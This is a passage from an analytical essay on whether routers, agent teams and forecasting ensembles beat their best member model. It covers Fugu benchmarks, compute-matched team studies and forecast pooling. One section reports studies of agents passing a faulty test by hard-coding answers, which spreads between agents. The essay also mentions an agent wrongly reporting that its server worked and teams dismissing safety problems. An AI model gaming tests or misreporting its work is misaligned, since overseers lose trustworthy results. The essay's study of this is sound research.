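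| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1) |
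| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best worker on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three, but some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. On SWE-Bench Pro it leads by 4.5 points, a substantial margin given that the three workers' scores range from 54.2 to 69.2. On Humanity's Last Exam it leads by 0.2 points, or five of 2,500 questions, which is well within chance. It trails on SciCode by 0.2 points, less than one of the 288 subproblems.

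Fugu's result on SWE-Bench Pro shows that routing between models can do worse than using one of them alone. Fugu scored 59.0, about 10 points below Opus 4.8, a worker it could have chosen at every step, and slightly below the three workers' average of 60.7. But on Terminal-Bench, another test of long technical tasks, it beat every worker. According to Sakana AI, Fugu mostly used GPT-5.5 there but switched to Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging.

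The scores in the table don't all come from the same test conditions. Sakana AI took most of the workers' scores from their developers and the rest mainly from public leaderboards, and its own set-up sometimes differed from theirs. For LiveCodeBench, where Fugu-Ultra has its largest lead, Sakana AI changed the grading program to stop it rejecting some valid solutions, but took the workers' scores from a separate evaluator, Vals AI. If Vals AI's program also rejected valid solutions, part of the lead is due to grading. LiveCodeBench Pro is a fairer comparison because Sakana AI ran the workers itself, and Fugu-Ultra leads by 2.4 points on that test.

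The comparison doesn't match computation either. A Fugu-Ultra answer may involve five steps, each carried out by a frontier model with unlimited tool use. The single models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, but the comparison doesn't include Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 attempting each task several times and combining the results. Given the findings of Li and colleagues, that would be the most useful baseline to add.

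A better-controlled experiment tested automated research. Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 successive experiments to improve the training of a small language model, with the same tools and computing budget per experiment. Averaged over three runs, Fugu-Ultra reached an error of 0.9774 and the best single model reached 0.9781. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs of either system, so three runs are too few to show which is better.

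Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead on a task with no public benchmark, which was to work out the reading order of classical Japanese letters whose characters are scattered across the page. Each system wrote a program for the task and improved it through the same search procedure. On 25 pages annotated by an expert, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for Fugu.

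### Later versions

Sakana AI has updated the products several times since. Its *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, from July 2026, reports gains of up to 7.9 points after newer frontier models joined the pool. The largest gain exceeds any lead Fugu-Ultra had over its best worker in June. The company also released a version for computer security in July, which scored 86.9% on the CyberGym benchmark, according to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*.

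Two more versions followed in September. Fugu Max has the largest pool so far, including many open and specialised models, and is meant to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) lists Fugu Max's price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The output price is 40–60% below that of three rival models. On seven of ten benchmarks, Fugu Max offered a better combination of cost and performance than any single model in the comparison. This is some evidence against Roth's hypothesis that simple combinations can't do much better than single models at the same price, although a trained coordinator is hardly a simple combination and prices change quickly.

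Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, including SWEFish, which Sakana AI built from its own coding work. Its biggest lead was on Chartography, a test of reading charts, where it scored 48.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.5. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra were not in the pool, which makes the results useful to customers who can't get access to those models. But the announcement doesn't list the models in the pool with their scores, so it doesn't show whether Fugu Ultra v2 beat the best of them.

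The scores in all these announcements come from Sakana AI's own tests of Fugu. Their outside evidence is comments from early users. One software engineer said Fugu-Ultra found more than twenty problems in a code review where other tools flagged about three. This doesn't show which review was better without a check on how many of those problems were real.

### What the gains consist of

Fugu-Ultra scores above the average of its three reported workers on every benchmark, but Fugu scores below the average on MRCRv2 and SWE-Bench Pro. A router can score below even the average of its models when it consistently sends one kind of task to the wrong model.

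The best-member test depends on whether "best" means the best model overall or the best model on each benchmark. The published scores allow both comparisons. The table gives average leads in percentage points. For Trinity, the single model fills all three roles.

| System | Benchmarks | Lead over the best model overall | Lead over the best model on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
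| Conductor | 7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 11 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Fugu | 11 | 1.4 | −0.9 |

Much of the advantage therefore comes from using the right model for each type of task. A fixed rule could do this if it recognised the type, which may be easy. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the coordinator's internal state to identify, without error, which of the four benchmarks a question came from.

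The remaining 1.4 or 1.5 points could come from finer choices within a benchmark, from workers correcting one another, or from extra computation. Li and colleagues got gains of about the same size, on a different test, by having one model answer several times and combine its own answers. Trinity comes closest to passing the best-member test, because its single models had a comparable number of turns. Fugu-Ultra has beaten its best worker on several benchmarks, but not yet with equal computation.

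None of these experiments properly applies the no-member test. Xu and colleagues come near it by comparing Trinity with an ideal router over the seven models. Trinity came close to the router's score on three of four benchmarks but didn't exceed it, so its results don't require a new ability. Sakana AI describes individual cases that look more like a new ability. On a question about the rules of a computer game, Gemini and GPT each gave a partly wrong answer, and a second call to Gemini combined the correct parts. In a programming task, GPT-5.5 built a package server and reported that it worked. Opus 4.8 found that the check had reached a different server, left over from earlier, and GPT-5.5 then fixed the problem. These cases show how one model can catch another's mistake, but they don't rule out that a single model could have succeeded alone with repeated attempts.

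The combined systems cover many fields because their worker models do. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 could all attempt every benchmark in Sakana AI's comparison. Single models also wrote programs that far outperformed the simple starting method on the Japanese letters, a task no public benchmark covers. The coordinator improved the results on that task, but single models could already take on an unfamiliar problem without it.

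## Experiments with teams of agents on long tasks

Fugu-Ultra plans at most five steps at a time, but many jobs require far more. An agent may have to search dozens of documents, edit files and respond to the result of each action, and agents in a team must also keep one another informed. The best-member test, with equal tools and computation, can show whether the extra agents help enough to justify the added coordination.

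### A compute-matched comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran such a test with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (These researchers, at Google and MIT, are not the Kim and colleagues who measured shared errors.) They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each made up of copies of one model:

- In an independent team, the agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
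- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, hands out the parts and checks the results, usually over several rounds.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents read one another's work and debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message one another directly.

There were 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with one model missing from two of them. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative difference from it for the best and worst kinds of team.

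| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
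| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The success rate in financial analysis rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. In planning, it fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with an independent team. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

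The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had covered much. A centralised team split the work among three agents that did not have to wait for one another. One covered the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

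A failed PlanCraft run shows what happens when a task has no such parts. The task was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent did it in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe is instantaneous, and all three agents could already see the inventory, so only the third did anything useful. The other two used up budget, as did the messages between agents. The orchestrator had divided a job that was better left whole, which was enough to put the team behind even if no agent made a mistake.

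The token budgets may not have been as equal as intended. Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same number of tokens, but they also report that centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents, with about a third as many successes per token. This implies that the teams used roughly three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

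### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to predict when a team helps. In this model, the main effect of adding agents is

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,\log(1+n),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $P$ is the single agent's success rate. The model measures both $P$ and $\log(1+n)$ in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket becomes negative once $P$ exceeds $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the costs of coordination tend to outweigh what little room for improvement remains.

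The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on the 0.040 estimate, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155). That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Some benchmark results are also exceptions to the threshold. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on Workbench, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did much worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where single agents were well below the threshold.

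The rule did better in a direct check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it matched the outcome in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

The full statistical model fits weakly. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, with only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how the teams coordinated added very little. None of the five coordination measures (extra turns, message density, duplicated work, efficiency and error amplification) was a significant predictor on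 its own, and neither was the number of agents.

Results on the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 configurations contain less information than 260 unrelated experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The clearest remaining effect was, unsurprisingly, that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. The model picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from benchmarks that were also used to fit it. It can't reliably predict success rates on a new kind of task.

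### Errors and the cost of coordination

In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose orchestrator checks the work. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

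Checking seems to reduce some kinds of error. Single agents overlooked a previously established fact in 16% to 25% of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8.3%. But additional communication channels create new errors. Hybrid teams misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of the shared state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

Coordination also takes up turns. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of reasoning turns grows roughly as

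$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

By this formula, a team of three takes about 24 turns and a team of six takes nearly three times as many, about 69. With a fixed budget, more turns means shorter ones, and Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of more than three or four agents can do too little reasoning per turn. The figure for six agents is an extrapolation, since most of their teams had no more than four members.

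They also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In centralised teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. In HuggingGPT, by contrast, a weaker coordinator ruined the results, probably because its workers were single-purpose models that could do nothing without precise instructions, while a strong general model can make sense of a poor instruction.

In other controlled tests, teams also often did worse than a single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. One design roughly matched the single agent's average, while the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and cost more. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a task.

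### How teams go wrong

To find out why teams fail, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 150 records of team runs with the help of expert annotators, who agreed closely on what had gone wrong. They identified 14 kinds of failure and then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven widely used frameworks. The failures fall into three groups:

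1. Problems of system design, as when an agent ignores the requirements of the task.
2. Misalignment between agents. Among the examples that *LumiMAS* (2025) lists are agents that withhold information others need, ignore what a colleague has told them, or drift away from the goal.
3. Problems of verification, as when a team stops too early or accepts a result without checking it properly.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports shares of 42%, 37% and 21% for more than 200 runs. Single agents can also ignore a requirement or forget to check their work, so only the second group clearly arises from working in a team. The PlanCraft failure seems to belong to the first group, because the division of labour was wrong from the start.

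The frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied mostly give their agents a common workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and act for different people. Some failures disappear in that setting, such as a shared conversation restarting and losing its history, while others arise only there. These differences matter for the patchwork hypothesis because the agents in an open network would belong to different owners.

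### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on a section of code that the researchers had assigned.

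With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Most of the coordinating agents' advantage may therefore come from their freedom to search anywhere, but the experiment did not test independent agents with that freedom.

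The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Using both methods would have found more flaws than either did alone. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, though they had started out identical. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

Bug hunting is easy to share among agents, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't stop another from finding the next. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, in which every part depends on others. All the games were bad. Agents based on two older models proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes, then abandoned most of them. Agents based on two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared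 files and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning the agents to specialised teams, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, so the range of ideas a team explores grows more slowly than the team itself. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, where the agents could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

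### Facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic also used the hidden profile, a test from research on human groups. Four agents discuss a decision, such as which of two candidates to hire, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option. Each agent also knows some facts that the others don't, and these reveal the right option. The group can succeed only if its members mention what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

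With most of the Claude models, groups of agents chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Together, the agents in these groups had all the facts they needed, but they based their choice on the ones they already shared. Groups using Mythos 5, the best model, chose correctly in about 85% of runs. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

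In the earlier experiments, a team's members could usually find out whatever the others knew. A network of narrow systems would be more like the hidden-profile test, because specialists are useful for knowing things that the others don't. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models can largely overcome the problem. But the improvement was in each member's general ability to recognise and weigh important evidence, which a narrow system would lack.

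*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a setting where agents were instructed to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models were not consistently more helpful.

Information also gets lost when each agent acts for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four environments tested. Current models could handle every individual request, so the differences reflect coordination more than skill.

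When researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for computing jobs, teams based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 64%. One reason was that many agents never did anything. In teams based on Sonnet 5, the share that acted at all fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen. In group orders and bookings, the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order nearly always received a message about one user's special request, but could see it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

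Simple rules fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked the agent from ordering while it had unread messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without the block. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had an extra agent with no jobs of its own, told to rank everyone's jobs by value. The remedies differed between environments, though, and a network that grows without a designer may have nobody to impose them.

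### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. Agents could pass that test only by writing code that produced the answer it expected, but the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

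When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

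Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. An accepted cheat also looks like permission, and many agents cited acceptance in their written reasoning. Among agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

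Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the test, the share was 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

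These results complicate the no-member test. If a team's score jumps when its members start sharing work, the cause may be a trick that passes an automatic check. The results also show that tests of single agents can miss how the same agents behave together. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026), agents in teams were less likely than single agents to look for safety problems in the whole system, and more likely to ignore or explain away any that arose. Having them criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. Anthropic found that simulated consultancies and software teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

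### Coordination through a shared workspace

Agents can share information without direct messages, and may do better that way. In the clinic scenarios of *Worse Together*, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams whose agents could. The agents without messaging could still read shared notes about each patient.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleMAS, a system built around shared notes. Its agents have no roles and never contact one another. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it can publish a short note with the result, the reasoning and references to earlier notes it used. Other agents can search the notes or follow the references. In one example, an agent trying to identify a person publishes a note naming a candidate, then another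 with a check of one clue. A second agent finds both notes through a search and combines them into a conclusion.

Each search returns only a fixed number of notes, so an agent doesn't have to read more as the group grows. To put the useful ones first, the system ranks note $m$ for query $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q,m) = s_m + \frac{\text{Rel}(q,m)}{\max_{m'} \text{Rel}(q,m')},$$

where Rel measures how well the words match and $s_m$ reflects how often other notes have cited this one. Each citation moves $s_m$ a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If the fraction is 0.2, two citations raise it from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36. The weight fades over time, so notes that nobody uses any more drop down the ranking.

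With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to sixteen raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 38.1% to 65.3% and on a set of formal mathematical proofs from 24.0% to 56.0%. Qi and colleagues also built a task in which agents look for contradictions planted in large collections of software documentation. Eight agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.5% of the contradictions, while one found 10.6%. ScaleMAS also beat debate, a central coordinator and parallel agents without communication at similar levels of computation. The margins could be modest with the stronger model, as on BrowseComp-Plus, where eight agents using notes scored 79.8% and eight that debated scored 73.0%.

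This is a much larger gain on BrowseComp-Plus than the 9.2% that Kim and colleagues found, but they divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas Qi and colleagues let the total grow with the group. The baselines for ScaleMAS don't include the natural comparison, a single agent allowed to work sixteen times as long. Part of the lead over other systems also appears with only one agent, which can use the notes as its own memory. Still, the comparison with parallel agents suggests that sharing results adds something beyond extra computation, partly because agents don't repeat each other's searches.

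### Tasks on which a team can beat its best member

Teams of agents showed the clearest gains on tasks whose parts can be done at the same time, such as reading different filings, searching different code or comparing different documents. Teams also help more when each result can be checked separately and when a single agent would run out of steps or memory before covering everything. They do badly when each step depends on the exact outcome of the last, when a single agent already succeeds about half the time or more, or when the decisive facts are scattered and no agent recognises their importance.

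A team of copies has no best member in the usual sense, so it should be compared with a single copy given the same amount of computation. Centralised and decentralised teams passed this version of the best-member test in financial analysis, provided their computation budgets were equal to the single copy's. None of these experiments shows a team passing the no-member test, because a single copy with more time might have completed the same tasks.

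Nearly all of these teams were copies of one general model, and their specialisation came from instructions or developed during the work. When Kim and colleagues combined different models, centralised teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, and decentralised teams gained only 2 points. These results are weak evidence about what narrow systems could do together.

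*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to testing that. It placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game where miners, woodcutters, alchemists and others have different abilities and must pool their resources. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks. The game's rules limit what each agent can do, but a general language model still decides what to ask for, whom to ask and when. Even so, the agents often confused their roles, stopped communicating or lost track of the shared plan.

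## Forecasts pooled from different operators' models

Teams of agents divide a job, but forecasters more often have every model answer the whole question and then average the answers. Each forecast can later be checked against what happened, so there are long records of how well this works. The models usually come from different operators, the organisations that build or run them. The older records cover narrow models of epidemics and storms, and the newer ones language models that forecast world events.

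### Epidemics and hurricanes

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began collecting forecasts in April 2020. More than 90 groups from universities, companies and elsewhere took part. Their models were strictly narrow. Some simulated how an infection spreads and others extrapolated recent counts, but none could forecast an election or a hurricane.

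For each state and week, a team forecasting deaths submitted 23 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, was the number that the team thought deaths had a 90% chance of staying below. For most of the period, the hub's ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each quantile, which limited the effect of any one badly wrong model. If three teams put the 90% quantile at 900, 1,000 and 4,000 deaths, the ensemble used 1,000, whereas the mean would have been almost 2,000.

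Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared this ensemble with 27 individual models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. From April 2020 to October 2021, the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths. A third of the individual models did no better than a naive baseline. The accuracy of individual models also varied a lot between places and periods, so a health department could not easily have known which one to trust.

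Pooling did not help much when all the models missed the same thing. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles again forecast reported cases better than other approaches, but even the most accurate forecasts were unreliable when case numbers changed quickly. While three of the waves were growing, the ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

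Hurricane forecasters pool weather models by averaging their track forecasts, which give the position of a storm's centre at several times over the next few days. The result is called a consensus forecast. *Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts Using an Ensemble of Dynamical Models* (Goerss, 2000) found that the average of three models had smaller errors than the best of the three. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long relied on such averages, and their official forecasts usually stay close to them.

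A single system, Google DeepMind's model, now predicts storms' paths better than those official forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season it was more accurate on paths, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and about as accurate on storm strength. Since the official forecasts draw heavily on consensus, the model has probably overtaken the average of the older models too. This doesn't count against averaging in general, because the model generates its own pool of possible tracks for each storm, though all of them come from one operator.

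The COVID-19 ensemble and the hurricane consensus were more reliable than their member models, but neither covered a new domain. A website offering both would cover two fields, but it couldn't predict how a hurricane evacuation would affect COVID-19 deaths in Florida. That prediction requires both kinds of knowledge in the same forecast, and averaging a storm track with a death count gives nothing useful.

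### An example with three forecasters

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters face ten similar questions, seven of which resolve as yes, and each forecaster gives one probability for all ten. Someone who says 80% scores

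$$0.7\,(1-0.8)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.8)^2 = 0.22.$$

The best such answer is 70%, which scores 0.21. The table compares three forecasters whose forecasts fall on both sides of 70% with three whose forecasts all fall below it.

| Errors | Forecasts | Individual Brier scores | Mean forecast | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | 40%, 80%, 90% | 0.30, 0.22, 0.25 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Shared | 40%, 60%, 50% | 0.30, 0.22, 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |

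The three forecasters have the same individual scores in both cases. Their mean beats all three when their errors offset, but when they share errors it does worse than the best of them and no better than always answering 50%. Individual scores alone are therefore not enough to predict whether pooling will help.

### Twelve language models and 31 questions

The best-known early test with language models, run in late 2023, is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024). It used 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in which 925 people made predictions. The topics included the Middle East, interest rates and Indian air quality. The researchers put each question to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B, within 48 hours of its opening. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the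 answers. Since nobody knew the outcomes yet, no model could have memorised them.

The median forecast of the twelve models had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median human forecast. The models averaged about 0.23 individually, so the pool was more accurate than its average member but less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which scored 0.15.

That second comparison is a little unfair to the pool, since choosing the best model instead would require knowing in advance which one it will be. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 had not done significantly better than answering 50% to every question. With so few questions, Schoenegger and colleagues could not show that GPT-4 was better than any other model except the weakest, Coral.

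The small number of questions, 31, also makes the lack of a significant difference between the pool and the human crowd (p = 0.85) weak evidence that they were equally accurate. The published figures imply a 95% interval from the models being about 0.07 better to about 0.09 worse. A further test, for equivalence, showed only that the true difference was probably below 0.081, which is more than the 0.06 that separated the human crowd from someone who always answers 50%. With scores this variable, the same method would need about 1,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.02. Comparing the two crowds question by question would probably reduce that number, but 31 would still be a small sample.

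The pooled forecasts also retained an error that many of the models shared, which was to overestimate the chance of a yes. The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the questions resolved as yes.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better than the models' own revisions, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

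### Learning how to weight the models

A simple average or median gives a weak model the same weight as a strong one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested whether a program could learn better weights. Fifteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, estimated probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. They had to answer without searching the internet.

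If a question's outcome is already public, a model may have read about it in training. Douven therefore set aside 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than that of ten models from commercial services on the original 208 questions, and 9% higher on the 94. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set and ninth on the 94, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

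On the clean questions, the mean of the fifteen models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median scored 0.343. Two methods trained on 160 older questions to combine the forecasts did better than every individual model. A small neural network scored 0.264, and a logistic regression, which is simpler and gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241.

This passes the best-member test, but the standard was low. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than every individual model and better than the neural network. Only the logistic regression improved on it, and not by much. A large part of the gain may have come from making the forecasts less extreme. Douven found that a formula using only two models did nearly as well as the logistic regression, with a score of 0.243:

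$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}} - p_{\text{Claude Haiku}})}}.$$

The difference in the exponent always lies between −1 and 1, so this formula can only produce forecasts between about 27% and 73%. When the models' confident forecasts are often wrong, a rule that never gives a confident forecast has an advantage, even if its forecasts contain no information about the questions.

But caution doesn't explain everything. Another measure is how often a method gives a higher probability to a statement that proved true than to one that proved false. Guessing would score 50%. The simple mean scored 49.8%, the logistic regression 63.3% and the neural network 65.7%. The trained methods therefore used some information that the mean lost.

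Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. The logistic regression tended to give large weights to models whose errors were less like the others', and a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pool's forecast. With fifteen related models and only 160 training questions, the weights could easily change with new data. Douven also notes that the weights were fitted to questions whose answers some models may have known.

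Human traders did far better than any of these pools. On the original 208 questions, the mean of the models scored 0.266, slightly ahead of the best single model at 0.273. The market price on the date the newest models' training data ended scored 0.132, and the final price scored 0.098. Douven argues that this is compatible with the earlier result on 31 questions, because a market is a harder comparison than a tournament. Market traders choose the questions they know about and react to one another's bets.

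### How similar the errors are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly measured how similar the errors of different models are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, answered 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, while the human community scored 0.084. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula for correlated errors gives 1.2.

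The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors overstates how similar the models are, and it doesn't prove that they reason the same way. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the questions resolve as yes, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are far too low when the answer is yes and far too high when it is no. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions.

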